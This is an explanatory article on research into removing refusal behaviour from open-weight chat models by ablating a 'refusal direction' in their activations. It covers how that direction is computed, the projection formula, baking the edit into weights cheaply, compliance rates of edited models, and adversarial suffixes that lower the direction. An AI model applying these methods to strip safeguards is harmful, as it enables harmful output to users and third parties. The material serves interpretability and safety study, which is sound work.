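# Removing safety behaviour from open-weight models by activation editing: what it erases and what it leaves

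## How models learn to refuse, and what changes when the weights are public

Developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT to refuse requests that the developers judge harmful. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, which is called an open-weight model. Someone who has the weights can suppress much of the refusing without retraining the model, by cancelling one component of its internal activity. Hobbyists often call the result "abliterated", but "edited model" is a plainer name. The edit is narrow because refusing is only one of the ways a chat model learns to respond to dangerous or distasteful requests.

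### From predicting text to answering questions

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again. A chat assistant writes all its responses this way, including refusals.

Developers build such a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its prediction errors. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has picked up chemistry, law, insults, apologies and many human arguments about right and wrong, because all of these help it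 predict text. It still makes a poor assistant, because base models tend to repeat a question or invent further questions instead of answering, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of replies and shifts towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

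Few developers disclose how much of their models' training goes into safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the models' training data along with the weights. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two reasoning models, the pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. For the smaller one, safety data made up 89,642 of the 2,268,468 supervised examples, or about 4 percent, and about 6 percent of the 200,000 prompts in the preference stage. Safety training is therefore a small addition, made after the model has learned most of what it will learn. The proportions alone do not show that its effects are shallow, since a little data can change behaviour a lot.

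### Refusing, warning and explaining

The reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" only refuses. Other replies to the same request might give a reason, add a caution, make a moral comment or suggest something safer. These behaviours don't always occur together. A model can refuse without explaining itself, or answer in full and then add a warning.

Older safety training focused on refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the request suggested about the user's intent. The weakness was that refusal could depend much more on how a question was worded than on what the answer would contain. In the paper's example, two requests sought identical technical details about igniting a fireworks material. o3 answered the neutrally worded one in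 full and refused the slightly more suspicious one in a single sentence.

The replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, trains a model to choose among a direct answer, general guidance that stays within safety limits, and a refusal that comes with a brief reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply by a simple product:

r = h × s

Here s is safety and h is helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but barely helpful, so with invented scores of s = 1 and h = 0.2, its reward is 0.2. If the refusal also explains its reasons and suggests a safe alternative, h might rise to 0.6, which increases the reward. A model trained this way learns to refuse and to explain from the same replies, although refusing and explaining are different behaviours.

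Models also learn these habits together when they imitate sample replies. Ettinger and colleagues used another company's model, DeepSeek R1, to generate the sample replies for their safety prompts. A model trained on whole replies learns any caution or moral comment they contain along with the decision to decline.

To see how post-training changes a model's choice of words, Lin and colleagues checked how highly the corresponding base model ranked each token in a chat model's replies. Across 1,000 examples with one small Llama 2 model, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. In the three pairs of models they compared, only 5 to 7 percent of tokens fell outside the top three. Facts mostly appeared at the unchanged positions, while the changed positions contained connecting words, polite language, and words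 of caution and refusal, such as "However", "sorry", "Remember" and "cannot".

That result fits the view that post-training mostly teaches a manner of speaking, but the method overstates the support for it. At every position, the base model was reading the chat model's preceding words. Once a reply has opened with "I'm sorry, but", even a model without post-training will continue the refusal, so the rest of it counts as unchanged. The models were also small and from 2023. The disagreement has continued since. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises work on both sides, including a finding that performance keeps improving with more post-training data, which some researchers take as a sign that post-training changes more than style.

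None of this shows whether refusing and warning share one mechanism inside the model, but some engineers assume they can adjust the two separately. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method meant to make replies more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Activations and directions

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers. In a model with about seven billion weights, the list typically has around 4,000 entries. The model passes it through a stack of layers, often 30 or more, and each layer computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. If x₀ is the list at the start, then

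x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀), x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁),

and so on up the stack, where f₁ and f₂ stand for the calculations that the weights of each layer define. Those calculations also draw on the lists belonging to earlier tokens. By the end of a request, the list at the last token can therefore reflect the whole of it.

Researchers call the numbers at a given layer and token an activation, and the running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds to the sum rather than replacing it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The final sum determines the probabilities for the next token.

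Single entries in the list rarely mean much to a human reader, but combinations of them often do. Suppose a council records each house in a hillside town by its distance east and north of the station, and the ground rises towards the north-east. Neither coordinate alone gives how far uphill a house is, but 0.6 times the distance east plus 0.8 times the distance north does. A house 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the station is 180 + 320 = 500 metres uphill. For a house 400 metres west and 300 metres north, the sum is −240 + 240 = 0, so it is level with the station. "Uphill" is a direction on the map, and every house has a value along it, even though the council doesn't record that value.

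In a model whose activations are lists of 4,000 numbers, a concept lies along a direction when a fixed weighted sum of those numbers rises or falls with it. The concept might be how formal the text is, or whether it is in French. Whether this holds has to be tested, and it is true of some concepts and doubtful for others. The sum may track a concept without affecting what the model does next, so researchers have to change it and watch the output to learn whether the direction matters. A model also handles far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so directions overlap, and a change along one can disturb others.

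### Hosted models and open-weight models

Most people use chat models that run on a company's own computers, which they reach through an app or a programming interface. The provider of such a hosted model can add other safeguards around it, such as filters that screen requests and replies, records that reveal patterns of abuse, and rules about who gets an account. It can also change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

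In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare that case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw it. A developer can ship filters with open weights, but a user can easily switch them off, and nobody else sees what the model does on a private machine. The developer can then influence only the behaviour trained into the weights, which the user can also change.

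A company that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This account carries some authority because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, develops models itself. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, whose makers deliberately removed safety behaviour by various methods between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, in formats that run on home computers, so deleting the original upload does not remove the copies.

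Size still limits what people can do with a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, so mostly well-resourced groups can misuse them. The models that circulate in modified form are mostly smaller. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of the entries had between three and eight billion weights, small enough to fit on a good laptop.

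Open weights also have benefits. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Outside researchers can examine a model's internals, which they generally cannot do through a hosted interface, and much of the research on how refusal works needs this access.

### Four ways to change what a model does

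The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to change the prompt. This leaves the weights as they were, and the effect lasts only while the text remains in the conversation. Prompts can still have a large effect. Lin and colleagues gave base models three sample exchanges and a set of general instructions, and some then performed as well as versions that had gone through post-training. Prompting is also the only method available to every user of a hosted model.

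Activation editing leaves the model's weights unchanged. The software running the model intervenes partway through the calculation and alters the activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. One such edit, called ablation, sets the activations' component along a chosen direction to zero and keeps the rest, so two sets of activations that differed only along that direction become identical. Suppressing refusal involves ablating the refusal direction, along which activations for refused and accepted requests differ on average. The effect stops when the software stops intervening. Users of a hosted model normally can't make this edit, because the calculation runs on someone else's machine.

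Further training changes the weights themselves, through the same process of example and correction that produced the model. The changes spread across the network and depend on the examples; nobody chooses them individually. They can have unintended effects, and Tse and colleagues point to evidence that even ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models under the company's control. By 2023, before the activation edit became known, people were circulating models they had retrained not to refuse. The number of newly created models without safeguards on Hugging Face grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025).

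Finally, someone can calculate a specific change to the weights and make it directly, without training on any examples. Ablation can be done this way. The edit changes the weights so that the layers no longer add a given component to the running sum, which removes the need to cancel it each time the model runs. The model behaves much as it would under the temporary version, but the change is saved in the file, so anyone who downloads a copy gets it without needing to know how it works.

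## How the edit suppresses refusal

The edit came out of research into how chat models refuse. In the winter of 2023–24, a small group of researchers tried to trace refusal through the separate components of a model, but they found only a rough outline. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same internal signal, and that once this signal is present, the model writes its whole reply as a refusal. In an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they used this hypothesis to predict that erasing the signal would stop the model from refusing and that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

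### Removing the direction and adding it

The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to a single request, such as its topic or length. The difference is the refusal direction, a list of numbers that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one.

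Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction made refusals much rarer and unsafe replies much more common. Adding it instead made the models refuse harmless requests. One model from Google's Gemma family normally listed three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

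The April 2024 post credits earlier work that had added a "harmfulness" direction to another model and raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by eight percentage points. The post's new result was that removing a single direction stopped models from refusing when they wrote full replies.

A direction can track something without affecting what the model does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a model in which the moral framing of a question is easy to read from the activations but has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The case that the refusal direction does affect behaviour depends on the results of both removing it and adding it.

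Removal alone is ambiguous, because a badly damaged model also stops refusing. Replies to harmless requests are evidence against that explanation. In a sample from Meta's Llama-3 8B, the edited and original models gave nearly the same answers, often word for word, though the edit does lower some benchmark scores. Addition alone is ambiguous too, since any large disturbance might make a cautious model refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B. Amplifying internal features associated with harmful requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, while random changes of the same size produced no refusals in 150 trials. The effect was small, but it depended on which features the researchers amplified.

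When removing a signal stops a behaviour and adding the signal produces it, the signal seems both necessary and sufficient. Either result could still have an unusual explanation, but a single explanation would have to account for both.

Arditi and colleagues also found evidence that the edit does not merely block certain words. When they asked the edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a sentence the original model had used to refuse a request, it did so. When they asked which of five requests it would turn down, it named the same three as the original model, though its reasons were muddled. These are single examples from one model, but they suggest that the edited model could still write a refusal and say when one was due, even though it had mostly stopped refusing actual requests.

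### What the projection does to an activation

Ablation is a projection, which means that it flattens the activations along one line. If x is an activation and r is the refusal direction, the edited activation is

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by that amount gives the part of x that lies along r, and the formula x′ = x − (r·x)r subtracts this part. r must have length one for the subtraction to be exact. Then r·r = 1, so r·x′ = r·x − (r·r)(r·x) = 0 for any x.

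Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see the effect. Suppose r = (1, 0), so that the first number carries the refusal signal, and suppose a harmful request produces the activation (3, 2). Then r·x = 3, and the edit gives

(3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2).

Suppose also that the model's activations indicate harm along a second direction, (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with r. The edit lowers the harm reading for this request from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. It also moves a harmless request from (0.2, 0.1) to (0, 0.1), which lowers its harm reading from 0.2 to 0.08.

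| Invented request | Activation before | Activation after | Refusal signal | Harm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | 3 → 0 | 3.4 → 1.6 |
| Harmless | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.08 |

The edit removes the refusal signal. It also lowers the harm score, because the refusal and harm directions overlap. The harmful request still scores 20 times as high on harm as the harmless one, so the two remain easy to tell apart.

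The example assumes that the two kinds of request also differ in some way that r does not capture. That may not hold in a real model, where r is the difference between the average activations for each kind. Removing r makes those averages identical at the point in the model where researchers measured them, because they differ only along r. Individual requests can still differ there, and the averages can differ in other directions elsewhere in the model. The arithmetic therefore shows that a model could lose its refusal signal and still recognise harm, but only measurements on real models can show whether this happens.

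The example also shows why the edit disturbs harmless requests so little. A projection removes only as much of the signal as is there, which is very little for a harmless request. Subtracting a fixed amount, say 3, from the first number of every activation would also move the harmful request to (0, 2), but it would move the harmless one from (0.2, 0.1) to (−2.8, 0.1), far outside the range the model normally handles. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting a fixed amount reduced refusals about as well as projection did, but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

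Building the same projection into the weights produces identical output. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. They argued that publishing the method would not change the risks of open weights much, because people could already retrain models not to refuse. In their comparison, retraining Llama-3 8B on harmful examples removed refusals at least as thoroughly as the projection, although retraining, unlike the projection, required a collection of harmful answers.

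### Two scores, and the effect of a system prompt

A reply can be harmless without being a refusal. When the researchers asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. They therefore scored each reply for both refusal and safety. The refusal score was a crude check for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The safety score came from a separate model that classified the content as harmful or not.

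The edit cut the share of Llama-3 8B's replies containing a refusal phrase from 95 percent to 1 percent, and the share judged safe from 97 percent to 15 percent. At least 14 percent of the edited model's replies were therefore judged safe despite containing no refusal phrase. Counting refusals alone would have overstated how often the edited model produced harmful content.

In a second set of tests, the researchers measured how often edited models complied with 159 harmful requests, again using a separate classifier to judge the responses. They ran each model with and without its default system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message. The results differed sharply between Meta's Llama-2 models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

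| Edited model | Complied, with system prompt (%) | Complied, without system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the content of the system prompts could not alone explain the gap between Llama-2 and Qwen. Llama-2's prompt told the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's told it only to be a helpful assistant. But giving Llama-2's prompt to two of the edited Qwen models made little difference. The 7B model still complied with 75.5 percent of the requests and the 14B model with 78.0 percent. The researchers then tried 12 different system prompts on the two smallest models in the table, and the wording mattered much more for Llama-2 7B than for Qwen 7B. Llama-2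 7B complied 30.0 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The researchers suggested that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general, but they left a systematic study to others.

Ablation holds the refusal direction at zero whatever the prompt contains. Llama-2 70B nevertheless complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests when given its system prompt. The model therefore had some way of avoiding harmful answers that did not depend on the ablated direction, though the classifier's figures do not show whether it actually declined the requests. This offers little protection in practice, because whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses its system prompt.

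### What the direction might stand for

The "refusal direction" is named for how changing it affects a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that what it represents remains unclear. It could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple description.

The method cannot settle this, because the harmful requests in the comparison differ from the harmless ones in two ways at once. They are harmful, and the model refuses them. A difference between the averages could reflect either fact or a mixture of both. The yoga reply is just as ambiguous. The model might have refused and then produced the sort of reason that usually goes with a refusal, or the added direction might have made yoga register as dangerous, with the refusal following from that. In the two-number example, pushing the harmless request along r to (3, 0.1) raises its refusal signal to 3, but it also raises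 its harm reading from 0.2 to 1.88. (Later researchers have tried to separate the two by studying requests that are harmful but not refused, and the reverse.)

One result suggests that the direction existed before safety training. The researchers took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, where it was strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They inferred that pretraining had already produced this representation and that safety training had connected it to refusal. That would fit a direction for something like harm, which a model could learn from ordinary text. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites later work which found that base models already refuse a good deal. This weakens the inference, because pretraining may also have produced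 some of the refusal behaviour.

### One direction or several

The best evidence for a shared refusal signal comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and tested newer models from several families. Ablating a direction computed from English requests greatly increased compliance in all the other languages. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also worked, raising compliance in most languages to nearly 90 percent or higher. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B complied with 57 percent of harmful requests before the edit, ablating the English direction raised the figure to 87 percent. The translated requests used different words, and in some languages a different script, so the direction can't depend on particular English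 words. But because the requests were translations of one another, the study could not show whether refusals made for different reasons also share a direction.

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. A question may be incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

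When the researchers added these directions, however, the differences mostly disappeared. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse more than 90 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. This is weak evidence on its own that the directions have the same effect, since a strong enough push in any of them could drive refusal to its maximum, but the pattern was broadly similar at lower strengths. Joad and colleagues compare the effect to turning a single knob. The way the model refused did vary with the direction. With some directions it cited illegality and harm, and with others it stressed that it is not human or gave short replies expressing confusion.

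Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly. With the safety direction ablated, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, impossible or humanising requests they had refused before. When the researchers ablated a single direction that reflected all 11 types of refusal, the models stopped refusing 70 to 87 percent of the harmful requests in a mixed test. This suggests a large common component with smaller specialised ones. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the activations down into many simpler features. A small core of features was active across all types of refusal, and many others were specific to one or a few types.

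The same division appears on a smaller scale in Gemma 2 9B. Khindkar and Povarova compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. Suppressing features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 percent and did not change refusals to reveal instructions. Suppressing features linked to questions about the model cut refusals to reveal instructions from 100 to 35 percent and barely affected refusals of harmful requests. They then added the harmful-request direction while the model was declining to reveal its instructions. It still declined, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of equal size, the rate was about 1 to 2. Each test in this pair of experiments used only 10 to 20 requests, so the percentages are rough.

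*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for refused harmful requests vary mainly along one direction, while those for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses spread across more directions. Removing one direction may therefore miss much of what causes the mistaken refusals.

All these studies began with averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation method to search for directions with the right effects. Adding such a direction had to increase refusal steadily, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones alone. They found many, and the directions formed cones. A cone here contains every direction that one can make by adding together a few basic directions in any positive proportions:

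r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0.

If b₁ points east on a map and b₂ points north, the cone covers every bearing from due north to due east. It excludes negative proportions because moving backwards along a basic direction would reduce refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five basic directions in every model they tested. Performance fell as they added more, particularly in small models, where many of the directions sampled from the larger cones had little effect.

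The basic directions in a cone are at right angles and each suppresses refusal on its own, but they need not belong to separate mechanisms. Within one layer, removing a direction leaves the value along any perpendicular direction unchanged, but the next layer can mix them. For example, suppose the activation is again (3, 2), and the next layer computes a new first number by adding half of the second number to the first. The result is 3 + 1 = 4. Ablating the second number beforehand changes the result to 3, even though it leaves the original first number unchanged. In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

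They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions passed or came very close. Each was weaker than the original direction, and those found later were weaker still, but their effects added up. In a small Gemma model, ablating four or more together reduced refusal further than ablating the single direction of Arditi and colleagues. Ablating several averaged directions did not have this effect, which makes it less likely that the independent directions are copies of one signal.

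The search was biased, though, because its target replies came from models in which the researchers had already ablated the original direction. Every new direction was therefore trained to reproduce the results of ablating the old one. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that they may have missed other regions that control refusal.

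### What "mediated by" establishes

Saying that a direction mediates refusal means that harmful requests lead to refusals through it. The two interventions support part of this claim by showing that, in the models tested, changing the value along the direction changes whether the model refuses. The word "single" in the paper's title is harder to defend. One direction is enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests under many conditions, but the Llama-2 results and the later searches suggest that it is not the only route to refusal.

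An intervention may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed this for a related intervention, in which researchers replace the value along a direction with the value from another input. A made-up network with three numbers shows how ablation could mislead in the same way. The first and third numbers copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is the third number plus twice the second, so the first has no effect. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which comes entirely from the third number.

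Ablating the direction that combines the first two numbers equally changes the activation to (2.5, −2.5, 5), so the output is 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The output is also 0 for every other input. Adding a positive amount along this direction raises the output, so the direction passes both tests that the refusal direction passed. Yet in normal use the network gets its answer from the third number, which the edit doesn't change. The edit works by making the second number, which is normally zero, cancel the third number's contribution to the output.

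Directions found by optimisation are especially prone to this problem, because the search selects for any direction that produces the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* argues that such training can make an intervention's effect larger than anything the network produces on its own. That caution applies to the cones and independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues. A direction computed as a difference of averages is less prone to the problem because it reflects how activations vary in normal use. It can still mislead, though, since the misleading direction in the example also varies with the input.

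Some evidence comes from changing only the text, without editing the activations. Certain strings of apparent nonsense, placed after a harmful request, make a chat model comply. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string lowered the value along the refusal direction almost to the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The direction and the behaviour thus moved together, though they tested only one string on one small Qwen model. Wollschläger and colleagues ran a similar check on one of their independent directions. Their strings lowered the value along it considerably, and the model complied 36 percent of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. This shows that text can change the value along the direction, but because they had searched for strings that would both lower the value and produce compliance, it does not show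 how much of the compliance was due to that change.

Even where the direction does carry the signal in normal use, the experiments do not fully explain how a model computes it from a harmful request or turns it into the words of a refusal. The April 2024 post says its authors did not fully understand either step and were unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models or different kinds of training. Most of the work on multiple directions has not tested whether it holds for larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues used no model above 14 billion weights, and Joad and colleagues used none above about nine billion.

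## The difference between suppressing a behaviour and unlearning it

We cannot conclude that a model has unlearned refusal just because the refusal edit is saved in its weights, since the edit's location does not establish what it leaves behind.

An edit to the activations can only suppress a behaviour, because it leaves the weights that produce the behaviour unchanged. An edit to the weights could remove everything that training built to produce the behaviour, or it could disable one part and leave the rest working. The refusal edit, when saved into the weights, removes one signal but does not change how later layers would respond to it, so the edit can be permanent and still only suppress refusal.

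### A model that never learned to refuse

Unlearning needs a point of comparison, and the usual one is a model that never met the material in question. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, write D for the training data, F for the part to forget and A for the training process. The unlearned model M should then satisfy

M ≈ A(D without F).

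Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining would produce one of many possible models. Exact unlearning requires M to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained model. A looser version allows some slack. For any set T of possible models,

P(M is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if a retrained model has a 20 percent chance of reciting a certain poem, the unlearned one may have a chance of at most about 23 percent. Shankar and colleagues consider the exact version computationally infeasible for large language models.

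A model retrained without the concept is rarely available for comparison. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note that repeating pretraining on a corpus that provably excludes a concept is expensive. They avoid this expense by testing models on authors invented for a benchmark, about whom no model could have learned anything.

For refusal, the natural reference is an assistant trained on the same helpful replies but no refusals. It should take less compute to build, because developers would have to repeat only the post-training. But this "helpful-only" assistant might still refuse occasionally, since base models already do. A stricter reference would also require removing refusals from the pretraining text, where they are common.

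An edited model and a helpful-only assistant would answer many of the same requests. Their insides could differ a good deal, as an invented model with two links shows. The first link, of strength a, turns recognised harm into a refusal signal. The second, of strength b, turns the signal into a refusal:

refusal = a × b × harm.

For a request with harm = 1, the possibilities look like this.

| Invented model | a | b | Refusal | Refusal if the signal is set to 1 | Refusal after one training step |
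|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Helpful-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hardly any of either link | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The helpful-only model has a = 1 because Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction is already active for harmful requests in base models. If they were right that safety training only connects this signal to refusing, the edit removes the signal, which a model with no refusal training would still have, and keeps the connection, which that model would lack. Along the ablated direction, the edited model is therefore further from the helpful-only model than the original was.

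In their survey, Shankar and colleagues propose three levels of forgetting. At the first, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. At the second, representation-level attenuation, the traces inside the model weaken but do not vanish. The third, true forgetting, requires a model whose behaviour and internal representations are equivalent to those of one trained from scratch without the material. They place most gradient-based methods at the first level and find none that reliably reaches the third.

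An edited model clearly reaches the first level, and it seems to reach the second because the refusal signal is gone. But the levels suit a memorised passage better than they suit refusal. Weakening the trace of a passage makes a model more like one that never read it, since that model has no trace at all. Erasing the refusal signal does not make a model more like a helpful-only assistant in the same way, because such an assistant probably has the signal.

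Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Shankar and colleagues accept it for copyrighted text that outsiders can extract only by prompting, but call for true forgetting when the material is hazardous and an adversary may have the weights. Suppression is enough for someone who edits a model to stop it refusing, because no opponent is trying to bring the refusals back.

### What a probe can find

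A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can distinguish two kinds of input, the activations carry information about the difference. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy on three model families before and after ablation of the refusal direction.

Such a result doesn't prove that refusal training has survived. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that a probe can already read harmfulness in base models, so a helpful-only assistant would presumably pass the same test. In the two-link model, harm equals 1 in every row of the table. A probe for the refusal signal would be a worse test, because it would find the signal in the helpful-only model and miss it in the edited one.

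A more informative probe would test for traces of the decision to refuse, separately from harmfulness. This may be possible, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) locates the two at different tokens. It is not yet known whether such a probe would still work on an edited model.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) illustrates what probes can and cannot show. It tests whether a model that has stopped reciting a memorised passage still encodes it. A probe trained on one memorised text and one paraphrase learns little more than which words occur in each. Rupa and Andy therefore trained the probe on several such pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen, so that it could succeed only by detecting something memorised texts have in common. As a baseline, they ran the same test on pairs in which the model had memorised neither text.

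In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the probe beat this baseline by an average of 32 percentage points across the layers. It also beat the baseline by 19 points in an untrained copy of the network with random weights, so more than half of the advantage, which would otherwise have been mistaken for memory, was there before training. The effect of training appeared in the later layers. At the last layer, the probe still had a 24-point advantage in the trained model but none in the untrained copy.

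A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their probe relied on, using the same projection that suppresses refusal. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64 to 16 points, but the model went on reciting the texts almost as before. When the projection is used on refusal, the behaviour mostly disappears but the probes still work. Together, the two cases show that either the representation or the behaviour can be mostly removed while the other remains largely intact, which is a reason not to treat the three levels of forgetting as stages that a model must pass through in order.

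A probe can fail even when the information it looks for is still in the model. Rupa and Andy also trained a model to make memorised and ordinary texts look alike along the probe's direction. Afterwards, a fresh probe put every unseen text in the wrong class at the last layer. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so an auditor would be wrong to record its accuracy of zero as complete erasure. Other kinds of classifier, or a probe that averaged over the whole text, could also recover much of what the training had hidden from the first probe.

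In *An Illusion of Unlearning*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) describe a pattern closer to the edited model in the table. They attribute the apparent success of many unlearning methods mainly to a mismatch between a network's last layer of features and the classifier that uses them. The features still separate the supposedly forgotten classes very well.

### Putting the signal back

If a behaviour has only lost its trigger, supplying the trigger should bring it back. When the edit is applied while the model runs, switching off the editing software is enough. When the edit is saved in the weights, a researcher could add the missing component back to the activations and check whether the model refuses. In the table, this makes the edited model refuse again but not the helpful-only model. Neither of the other tests distinguishes the two models as clearly.

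The experiment would need both an edited model and a helpful-only assistant, though. Arditi and colleagues made intact chat models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, and a saved edit leaves the later layers much as they were, so adding the direction to an edited model would very likely make it refuse again. But base models also have the direction and sometimes refuse, so adding enough of it might make a helpful-only assistant refuse too. In that case, the return of refusals in the edited model would be weak evidence about what safety training had left behind. How the two models compare is not yet known.

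*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair on this principle. When further training on a specialised subject has made a model refuse less often, the method writes the original model's refusal direction into the new weights. This can only work if the specialised model can still turn that direction into a refusal. However, the damage there comes from fine-tuning, which spreads its changes across the network, whereas an edited model has lost one specific component.

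Another way to supply the trigger is to write the first words of the reply. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless examples. Starting their replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" made them comply much less often with harmful requests. The paper argues that the models must still have their safety knowledge, since a fixed phrase contains none. It concludes that fine-tuning had disrupted the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a base model tends to continue a refusal that someone else has begun, and a helpful-only assistant might do the same.

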